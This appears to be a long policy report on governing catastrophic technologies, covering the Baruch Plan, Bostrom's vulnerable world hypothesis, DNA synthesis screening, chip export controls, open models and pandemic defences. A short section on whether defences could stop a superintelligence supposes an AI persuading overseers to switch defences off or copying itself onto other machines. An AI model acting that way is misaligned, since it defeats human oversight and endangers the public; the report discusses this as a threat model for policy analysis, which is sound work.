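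The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without its veto clause. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that the US administration had also lost whatever hope of agreement it had by the middle of 1946. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more causes than were needed to produce it.

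The clause would also have changed less than Baruch suggested. Without a veto, a majority could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, but other countries would still have had to fight it to enforce the punishment. Soviet leaders, who saw most of the commission's members as friends of the United States, could easily have seen the clause as a way to legalize a war against their country.

### The same plan for chips and viruses

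An authority for advanced AI could borrow the consultants' best idea and be the only body allowed to run very large training sites. Any other site of that size would then be a violation, and inspectors would not have to judge what its owner meant to do there. But private companies lead AI development, and the technology already has great economic value. Zaidi and Dafoe think states could control the nuclear supply chain with relatively little disruption to industry, which is much harder with chips. The year of warning would also disappear, because a government that seized one of the authority's data centres could start using a finished model the same day.

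Smallpox shows both the appeal and the limits of a global authority over pathogens. By international agreement, only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the live virus, under the WHO's supervision. Yet in 2014, workers clearing a storage room near Washington found vials of smallpox from the 1950s that nobody had known were there. The vials fit in a cardboard box, which makes such a stock much harder to detect than a uranium industry, with its mines and huge plants.

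### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known modern argument for a global authority, made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), does not depend on any particular technology. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened after 1933 if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even in his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, and people live without glass or electricity under constant police surveillance.

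The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
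- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve their common problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and governments follow their own interests, and a few actors, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people. That is more than double the share of humanity killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks people could reasonably accept drastic changes to avoid outcomes much less severe than extinction.

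He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to reply | Global governance |
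| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, so that every state regulates |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that careful people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody less careful follows |

An engineered pathogen could be what Bostrom calls a Type 1 vulnerability, a technology that makes it easy for a few people to devastate civilisation. He imagines an agent that could kill billions and that five semi-skilled people could make in a year, and he thinks civilisation would then probably last only a few years. A race to superintelligence could be a Type 2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors have incentives to do things that would devastate civilisation. The leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead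 to someone more reckless.

Bostrom pairs policing within states with governance between them because either can fail without the other. Perfect policing in one state cannot stop a release in another, and a treaty that binds every government cannot stop a lone attacker whom no government can detect. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would need such policing, and some institution would have to compel any state that refused. Bostrom compares a state that refused to a failed state that shelters pirates, though he accepts that it might be otherwise well governed and might simply value its citizens' privacy.

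His conclusion is more cautious than this comparison suggests. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world governance, because he thinks people already know them, and he does not say whether they outweigh the benefits. His argument supports building these powers only to the extent that the hypothesis is probable.

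### The price of watching everyone

Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a scenario he calls the High-tech Panopticon, in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. Bostrom calls the tag a "freedom tag" and says the name is intentionally Orwellian.

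He writes that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. There were about 7.6 billion people at the time, so:

$140 × 7.6 billion ≈ $1.06 trillion

This cost is less than 1% of world output only if output exceeds $106 trillion. In 2018, output was roughly $86 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the cost about 1.2%. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output was roughly $130 trillion and the cost about 0.8%. Bostrom does not say which measure he used, but his claim holds only at purchasing power parity. Market rates would suit cameras and chips that most countries import, while purchasing power parity would suit the wages of local officers.

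Who pays matters more than the difference. In the poorest countries, $140 is a large part of an average person's yearly income, so richer governments would have to buy the system for them and would probably expect to control it. The $140 is also an assumption about future prices, not an estimate of the current cost.

Even excellent software would raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged only one person in a million each day, officers would have to deal with 7,600 innocent people daily. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Even if the true figure were ten in a million, ten days of false alarms would equal the number of real would-be destroyers in the world.

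Bostrom's best argument for starting early is that a government could not build such a system in the hours or days after someone published a simple recipe for mass destruction. It could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could turn on.

### Whether the premise is right

The economist Robin Hanson doubted the premise when Bostrom circulated the paper. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he notes that many people in technology believe small groups can do increasing damage, but says he has never seen a data series showing this. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can kill no more people now than two thousand years ago. He also cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons' lethality per dollar and found no strong trend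 in what small actors can do.

Hanson also objects to Bostrom's method of basing policy on unlikely disasters. He suspects that it produces bad policy, just as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law. People can imagine catastrophes that more government would prevent, but also ones that it would cause. He thinks Bostrom should have looked for new dangers of governance as hard as he looked for new benefits.

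A supporter of the hypothesis can answer the first objection by arguing that a black ball might be a sudden discovery that no earlier trend would reveal. But this answer makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis. A government that wanted to put a camera on every citizen would need firmer grounds, such as evidence about a particular pathogen or AI system.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that developing technology need not be like drawing balls blindly from an urn. Engineers build new technologies from existing ones in steps they can explain, so he thinks researchers could map which inventions lead to which others and identify the dangerous ones in advance. Governments could then steer research away from them instead of policing everybody afterwards. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals,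 not a criticism of them. Bostrom wants societies to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but he does not believe this can solve the problem permanently. Attackers could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies. And if B's scientists ignored the map, other states would still need some way to stop them.

Ćirković's second proposal is that totalitarian rule produces a significant fraction of the people who want to destroy civilisation. If so, surveillance could create some of the enemies it is supposed to catch. His main illustration is fictional. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards kill her father during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. The real record is mixed. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, recruited its members in democratic Japan.

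Having fewer such people would help less than one might expect. Suppose that 1,000 people would use a new weapon, and that devastation takes somewhere between 1 and 1,000 attackers, with each tenfold step equally likely. With 1,000 willing attackers, disaster is certain. If their number falls to 500, the probability is still

log 500 / log 1,000 ≈ 0.90

With a million willing people and a range from one to a million, halving their number lowers the probability only to about 95%. This matches Bostrom's estimate that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by 5% or 10%. The same arithmetic weakens Ćirković's warning that surveillance could create more would-be destroyers, because they would add only modestly to the danger as long as surveillance caught nearly all of them.

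### Tyranny with nowhere to flee

A world government that could see everything might never fall. If it became tyrannical, there would be no other country to invade it, broadcast to its people or take in those who fled. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany. East Germans could watch West German television, and thousands of them escaped through Hungary in 1989. Immanuel Kant, who wanted a league of free states, warned in 1795 that a single world monarchy would become a soulless despotism. Bostrom concedes much of this, writing that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

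Such a tyranny could be permanent, so it might be worse than the devastation the authority was meant to prevent. Societies can recover from devastation, as Europe did after the Black Death killed at least a third of its people. A global authority that lowered the chance of devastation by ten percentage points but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by five could therefore still do more harm than good. Nobody knows how much such an authority would change either chance.

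Honest officials would make mistakes too, and nobody could escape those mistakes by moving to another country. In the first months of COVID-19, the WHO did not recommend masks for healthy people in public, while several Asian governments encouraged them. The WHO changed its advice in June 2020. If every country had had to follow its first advice, nobody could have learned from the places that ignored it. This objection has less force for the most dangerous experiments, which fail Brandeis's test that an experiment put nobody else at risk. But a global authority could also cause an accident. If it ran the only laboratory allowed to work on a deadly virus, and its own inspectors judged the laboratory safe, no other government would have the right to overrule them.

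A global authority could also give great power to the people who run it. Baruch wanted the Authority to be the world's leader in atomic knowledge, so that it could recognise misuse. An AI authority built on the same principle would own the most capable AI systems in the world, and its directors might become more powerful than any president. In the High-tech Panopticon, officials could read everything that judges, journalists and opposition politicians typed. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower could fill the role if it was able to impose emergency measures on everyone else. Officials in Washington and Beijing would each regard that outcome as a defeat unless the superpower was their own country.

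### A smaller authority, divided

Supporters reply that the authority needs only a few powers. Bostrom's hypothesis supports giving it the power to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle potentially devastating disputes between states, but gives no reason for it to run schools, set taxes or regulate religion. Bostrom also suggests starting with partial measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

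Divided control could make abuse harder. Under what Bostrom calls structured transparency, several independent bodies would have to give permission before the surveillance system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. In one version, the software would show a suspicious recording, without names or faces, to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the police would receive it only if at least ten agreed. He admits that it is uncertain whether this is achievable in practice. A treaty could also divide the authority, with one body to write the rules, another to inspect and a court to hear appeals. The consultants of 1946 wanted the Security Council or another UN body to oversee their Authority, much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They also wanted to leave as much work as possible in national and private hands.

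These limits would have to remain workable after new discoveries. Baruch and the consultants both accepted that the line between dangerous and safe work would move and somebody would have to redraw it. Letting the authority redraw it alone would allow its powers to grow without limit, while requiring every state to agree would give State B its veto back. Requiring approval by a large majority of states, with review by a court, is probably the best compromise, although the countries with the leading AI companies could be outvoted on the subject they care about most.

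A narrow authority would also need much less surveillance for some dangers than for others. It could monitor the largest data centres without monitoring the public. The same is largely true of pathogens, as long as dangerous work still requires a proper laboratory and specialised supplies. Only a weapon that people could make almost anywhere would require monitoring everyone with cameras, and how close biology is to that point is disputed.

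### Three kinds of authority

A world state would have its own laws, police and army, and State B would be one of its provinces. It could close the laboratory as easily as a capable national government closes one today, but the fears about tyranny apply in full to such a state.

A body with narrow binding powers would leave states in place but could give them orders on a short list of subjects. The model is Baruch's Authority. The Spectator (1946) observed a week after his speech that even this would have required every state to surrender some sovereign rights. The Security Council already has the legal power to give such orders, subject to the veto. Without an army, a new body could enforce its decisions against a small country only if larger ones helped. It would have very little means of enforcing them against the United States or China, even with the legal authority to do so.

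States can also pool sovereignty by consent, as members of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, have done since 1958. Euratom is probably the existing body most similar to the one proposed in the 1946 plan. It legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian industries, although the companies that hold the material may use it. Inspectors from the European Commission may enter nuclear sites, and if someone refuses them entry, the Commission can ask the EU's Court of Justice for an order. The Commission can also punish a company by taking away its nuclear material or putting it under outside management, as it did with a fuel company in Lingen, Germany, in 1990.

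Euratom's founders could accept this because they were neighbours building a common market and common courts. They also exempted military material, so the inspectors do not check France's nuclear weapons. Members can regain their sovereignty by leaving, as Britain did in 2020. Willing governments could create a similar community for dangerous viruses or large AI training sites. Its inspectors would have real powers inside member states, but they could enter State B only if it joined.

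## The view that supply controls and defences matter more than treaties

Even if State B joins no treaty, State A can restrict what its own companies sell, and B's laboratory may depend on those products. A can also prepare its own population for an outbreak. Supporters of this view would put most of their effort into these two measures, since neither needs B's consent or gives anyone authority over B. They want to control a few critical supplies so that a catastrophe is hard to cause, and to build defences that work regardless of who attacks so that it is easier to survive.

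### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Biologists who need a stretch of DNA usually order it online. They send the genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these companies as one of the few points at which anyone can stop a dangerous design on a computer from becoming real genetic material. A careful supplier works in steps:

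1. It confirms the identity of every customer.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software finds a sequence of concern, meaning one that could help someone build a dangerous agent, staff check that the customer is a genuine researcher with a legitimate use for it.
4. The supplier ships the order, delays it or refuses it, and may report it to the authorities.

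Recent guidance from governments and industry largely agrees on these checks, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. Most suppliers that follow them do so voluntarily. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, whose members promise to screen both orders and customers.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, the head of a DNA company, argues that a legal duty to screen should replace this promise. He says screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale. He has a commercial interest in such a law, because it would impose the same costs on his competitors, but his account of the incentive is convincing. Screening software also needs constant maintenance. AI-designed proteins exposed a weakness that developers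 then patched, but the tools still vary in quality.

### What governments require

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced a 2024 framework with a stricter DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

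The penalties are serious, but they don't apply to private buyers. An estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for such a law. Until Congress passes one, a later president can withdraw the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University, quoted in Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), says NIST may also lack the money to do its part.

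The rules elsewhere are weaker or unfinished:

| Place | Position in November 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded researchers must use certified suppliers, in stages until October 2027 | Private buyers |
| European Union | A proposed Biotech Act would bind every supplier that sells in the EU | Not yet law |
| United Kingdom | Guidance on checking orders and customers since 2024 | Compliance is voluntary |
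| New Zealand | A bill would make screening compulsory | Stalled in a dispute over genetic modification |
| China | No national screening guidance | Suppliers decide for themselves |

The EU proposal is the most ambitious. Mehta and Hopkins (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026) report that it includes audits of suppliers and fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue, and they expect adoption in 2027. It has also raised a familiar objection about sovereignty. When a committee of Austria's upper house debated it in October, one member cited a warning from the country's federal states against handing ever more powers to the European Commission (OTS, *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, 2026).

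British ministers are considering a law on screening, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. In China, large suppliers such as BGI and Tsingke belong to the industry consortium and say they follow its rules. Even countries with strong biosecurity laws often wrote them for natural pathogens. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* gives the example of Singapore, whose export law covers synthetic DNA but whose domestic-use law lists only natural agents.

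### Suppliers that do not screen

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. The share of DNA that goes unscreened is smaller than those numbers imply, because other suppliers may screen without announcing it and the industry consortium has said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. But an attacker needs only one careless supplier, and consortium membership does not guarantee good screening. In a test the paper cites, most suppliers, including most consortium members, filled orders that they should have questioned.

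Strict rules in one country may also send customers to cheaper suppliers elsewhere that do fewer checks. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organisation that grew out of work by NTI, tries to make screening cheap enough to remove this advantage. It offers free screening software called the Common Mechanism, brings suppliers and experts together to agree on standards, and maps which suppliers screen, but it cannot force suppliers to screen. Researchers it interviewed in 15 African countries described little or no screening by the companies they used, mostly because few African governments have clear rules. Zakaria and colleagues recommend that such countries begin with basic checks, since small suppliers may not take part if faced with the most advanced standards.

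Supply controls need less diplomacy than a new treaty, but they still seem to need some. The United States buys roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, by Mehta and Hopkins' figures, and foreign suppliers would have to follow an American screening law to sell to those customers. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could reduce the risk from about half of global orders without any negotiation between governments. That would leave the other half, and about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China. ChinaTalk recommends adding DNA screening to the new talks between Washington and Beijing, because neither government has much reason to oppose it.

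Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, create another gap. Under the new American policy, a certified machine must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised. The policy covers only new machines. According to Wang, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science magazine that it encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but doesn't require them to. The gap should shrink as old machines wear out.

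Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, by its staff Monrad and colleagues (2026), also sets a target for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if suppliers meet both targets, screening will do little about a government's secret weapons programme, since a government can make its own DNA.

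### Restraint over mirror life

Scientists can sometimes stop a dangerous technology before anyone has a product to sell. Many biological molecules come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout.

Nobody has yet made mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating them without strong evidence that mirror life would be safe. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might have little defence against mirror bacteria. Viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect them. The group thought the technology was at least a decade away,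 and recommended that funders refuse to support attempts to create mirror bacteria.

The warning was persuasive because some of its authors had wanted to do this work themselves. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been trying to build a mirror cell but stopped. Scientists discussed the danger again in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. These steps are still voluntary. The BWC would forbid making a mirror organism as a weapon, but no treaty specifically bans making one for research.

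Restraint was relatively easy here because mirror bacteria offer few benefits and nobody had built a business on them. Mirror molecules are more useful because the body breaks them down slowly, so they could make long-lasting medicines. Researchers disagree about how much of this chemistry they would have to give up to prevent anyone from making mirror cells. By contrast, companies expect enormous profits from superintelligence and already employ thousands of people to pursue it.

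### Chips and open models

Advanced AI depends on a supply chain that a few governments can control. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most precise machines for printing them. In October 2022 the United States used this concentration to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on equipment the next year, all without needing China's agreement.

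The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, but smuggled chips still get through. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Better tracking could catch some smuggled chips. Chinese companies have also made their own chips and found ways to train capable models with fewer. American policy also changes. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, and less than a year later his administration tightened the limits again.

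A more basic limitation is that these controls slow developers in China but not American companies, which build many of the most capable systems. The controls would reduce the danger of superintelligence only if those companies used the extra time to make their systems safer.

Chip controls also do little about open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Running these models takes few chips, and users can remove many of their safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its study from a year earlier had put the gap at about a year. The two studies measured the gap differently, and open models may score misleadingly well on tests that developers have tuned them for. If a company discovered that its newest model could help somebody make a weapon, the public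 might be able to download a comparable model within several months, which would leave governments little time to respond.

Developers can make open models less dangerous by changing what the models learn. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute removed material related to biological threats from the text they used to train small models. The models did about as well as others on unrelated tasks, and remained resistant to later training on the missing material. This is promising, but the approach depends on every developer of a capable open model choosing to use it.

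### Delay, detect, defend

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed both supply controls and defences in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy published in 2022. He expects the number of people able to cause a pandemic to grow to thousands, and argues that deterring them all is impossible. He therefore recommends that societies delay the spread of that ability, detect any new pathogen early, and be able to stop it without waiting for a vaccine.

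Esvelt's proposals for delay include universal screening of DNA synthesis orders, which he thinks could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, and requiring laboratories to insure themselves against causing a catastrophe. His plan, the best known for defence, also includes a pandemic test-ban treaty. States would forbid experiments that identify which viruses could cause a pandemic, because Esvelt thinks publishing such a discovery would immediately give everyone the ability to cause one.

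To detect an attack, governments would sequence all the genetic material in samples from places such as sewers and airports, and look for any sequence that was becoming exponentially more common. This method could find a pathogen that nobody had seen before, whereas an ordinary test finds only the one it was made for. It would be especially valuable against what Esvelt calls a stealth pandemic, in which an infection spreads for a long time before people fall seriously ill, as HIV did.

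Earlier detection makes a large difference. If infections double every three days, they grow tenfold in

3 × log₂ 10 ≈ 10 days

A health service that detects the outbreak ten days earlier therefore faces about a tenth as many cases. Britain announced a new approach to biological surveillance in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). In October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats, backed by up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments.

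The last part of the plan is to keep people from infecting one another while essential workers keep food, water, power and hospitals running. Esvelt wants every such worker to have a comfortable, reusable respirator. The Economic Policy Institute counted about 55 million American workers in essential industries in 2020. At an assumed $40 each, respirators for all of them would cost

55 million × $40 = $2.2 billion

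The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024, so even a small chance of preventing such a loss would justify the purchase.

### Trials of masks and cleaner air

The equipment works only if people use it. In a large trial in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers gave out and promoted masks in some villages but not in others. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. The effect was modest, but most people still did not wear masks properly, and the masks were cloth and surgical ones, which fit much less tightly than respirators.

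Cleaner air protects even people who take no precautions themselves. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter what they recirculate, or disinfect it with ultraviolet light. Esvelt favours far-UVC, a short wavelength that kills microbes and appears harmless to human skin and eyes at recommended doses. In 2022 British and American researchers released bacteria into a room-sized chamber, and five far-UVC lamps reduced the number alive in the air by 98%. Results in real buildings have been less impressive. A trial of ultraviolet units in the shared areas of four Australian care homes, published in 2025, found no clear reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure, though a secondary analysis suggested about 12% fewer infections. Residents presumably still infected one another in bedrooms, which had no units.

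Weak defences can still stop an epidemic together. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R*₀ others, and two measures cut transmission by shares *a* and *b* independently, the new number is

*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

If a pathogen has an *R*₀ of 3, respirators that cut transmission by 40% and cleaner air that halves it would bring *R* down to 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9. The outbreak would then shrink, because each case would produce fewer than one new case on average. With an *R*₀ of 15, about that of measles, the same measures would leave *R* at 4.5, which would slow the epidemic but not stop it.

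Cleaner air should also reduce flu and colds in normal years, which gives governments a reason to pay for these measures even if they doubt the catastrophic risk.

### Vaccines and the problem of delay

Britain approved a COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut that time to 100 days. A 2024 modelling study estimated that vaccines on that schedule, together with faster manufacturing and fairer distribution, could have prevented about 8.3 million more COVID-19 deaths.

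Even 100 days could be too slow. The Omicron variant spread to most of the world within about 100 days of its discovery in November 2021. An attacker might also release a pathogen in many cities at once, so that distant countries would lose the weeks they usually have to prepare. Esvelt therefore relies first on equipment that governments can install or hand out beforehand. But governments tend to stop paying for defences once a crisis has passed. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies had developed fastest in 2020.

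Unless richer countries pay, this approach will also do little for governments that cannot afford respirators or new ventilation. The dispute over the Pandemic Agreement shows how hard it is to get such help even for vaccines. Rich countries have a selfish reason to contribute, because an outbreak that grows in an unprotected city will reach them through air travel.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, extends the argument to technology in general. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, especially those that no central authority has to run. He called this defensive acceleration, or d/acc, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He disagrees with people who would speed up every technology, and with those who would slow progress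 or leave it to a few trusted organisations.

He divides defence into four areas: resilient infrastructure, such as local power supplies; protection from disease; cybersecurity; and protection from manipulation. The first two concern the physical world. Almost everyone agrees who the attacker is in cybersecurity, but people often disagree about who is manipulating whom. He argues that a world in which defence is easy needs less central power. One of his examples is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and leave much authority with its cantons. If people could protect themselves from engineered pathogens, governments would have a weaker case for the kind of surveillance Bostrom describes.

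In cybersecurity, AI can already do some of this work. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. Programmers can go further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. Researchers did this for seL4, a small operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, but the proof took around 20 person-years. With AI, such proofs could take much less labour.

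Defenders also have to install the improvements. Microsoft had released a fix about two months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, but many organisations had not applied it. The attack disrupted hospitals across England and led to about 19,000 cancelled appointments. If AI systems begin to find flaws in hours, a hospital that takes two months to update its computers will be exposed for most of the year. Attackers can use the same AI systems as defenders, so which side has the advantage may depend on who gets access first. This is a reason to give defenders new models before everyone else.

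### Whether defences could stop a superintelligence

Critics think these measures would fail against the danger they fear most, a superintelligence trying to harm people. It could study the defences and choose an attack they did not cover, use several attacks at once, or persuade the people in charge to switch the defences off. Scher and his colleagues want to prevent such a system from existing because they do not think anyone could contain it. Their objection is strong if superintelligence arrives suddenly and has goals of its own. In that case, respirators and patched software might delay it a little, but nobody can say whether the delay would matter.

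This view is much stronger if AI progresses gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If AI systems improve over decades and many different people control them, defenders can respond to each advance in attack. Secure software would also make it harder for an early, imperfect AI system to copy itself onto other companies' machines. Defences are therefore worth having under either forecast, but they are a plausible substitute for limits on AI development only if progress is gradual.

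Buterin has moved some way towards the critics. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he worries that AI may advance too quickly for defences to keep up. He would first make those who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable for the harm it does. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. To make this possible, large AI chips would need weekly permission from three international bodies to keep working. The plan doesn't need every country's consent, because a few chipmaking countries could build this requirement into new chips without asking State B. It would still need the cooperation of the United States, which rejects international control of AI.

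## How much harm a small group or one state could do

All seven approaches leave gaps. Some suppliers will skip their checks, some states will stay out of any treaty, and some people will break any law. Governments routinely accept gaps like these. If one driver in ten ignores the speed limit, the limit still saves many lives, because each speeding driver can kill only a few people. That reasoning fails if a single breach could kill hundreds of millions. Supporters of a halt, of compulsion and of a global authority mostly believe a single breach could do that, so they think partial compliance is not enough. The case for relying on national laws or gradual treaty reform depends on each breach doing limited damage.

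### Why the number of actors matters

Suppose that *N* actors are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has the same probability *p* of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that one of them causes no catastrophe is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 0.1%, the results are:

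| Capable actors | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

A treaty that stopped 900 of 1,000 such actors would be very effective by the standards of most laws, cutting the yearly risk from 63% to about 10%. But the remaining 100 actors would still bring the risk over a decade to 63%. To hold the yearly risk from 1,000 actors at 1%, governments would have to reduce each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to about one in 100,000.

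The assumption of independence matters most when there are many actors. A method of causing a pandemic might have a 10% chance of being workable at all and, if it works, give each actor a 1% chance of success each year. Each actor's average chance per year is still 0.1%. But the risk from 1,000 actors is only about 10%, however many years they keep trying, because they all fail if the method is useless. With ten actors, the first-year risk is still about 1%. The formula also treats all actors alike, although a few skilled and determined people probably account for most of the danger.

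Nobody knows *p* or *N* well. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people who want to commit mass murder rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Researchers can roughly count the people trained in virology, but not how many of them would ever want to kill millions or how many would succeed if they tried.

History gives only a loose upper limit on the risk. Biologists have been able to engineer genes for about fifty years, and no attacker has caused a global catastrophe with an engineered pathogen. Fifty years without one would have been practically impossible if the yearly risk had been 63%, but there would still have been a 61% chance of it if the yearly risk had been 1%. The record therefore rules out the highest estimates of past risk, but not a risk that most governments would find intolerable. It also provides little evidence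 about a future in which AI changes what attackers can do.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, tried to make biological weapons before it turned to sarin. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs what went wrong, drawing on help from senior members, some of whom were on death row. Bleek, who worked on an early stage of that research, describes the cult's programme in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* as the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet found.

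By 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had done doctoral studies in virology. In 1990 members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases, but nobody seems to have fallen ill. In 1993 they released what they hoped was deadly anthrax from the roof of a building in a residential area. Neighbours complained about the smell. The police collected samples but did not test them until after the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway two years later.

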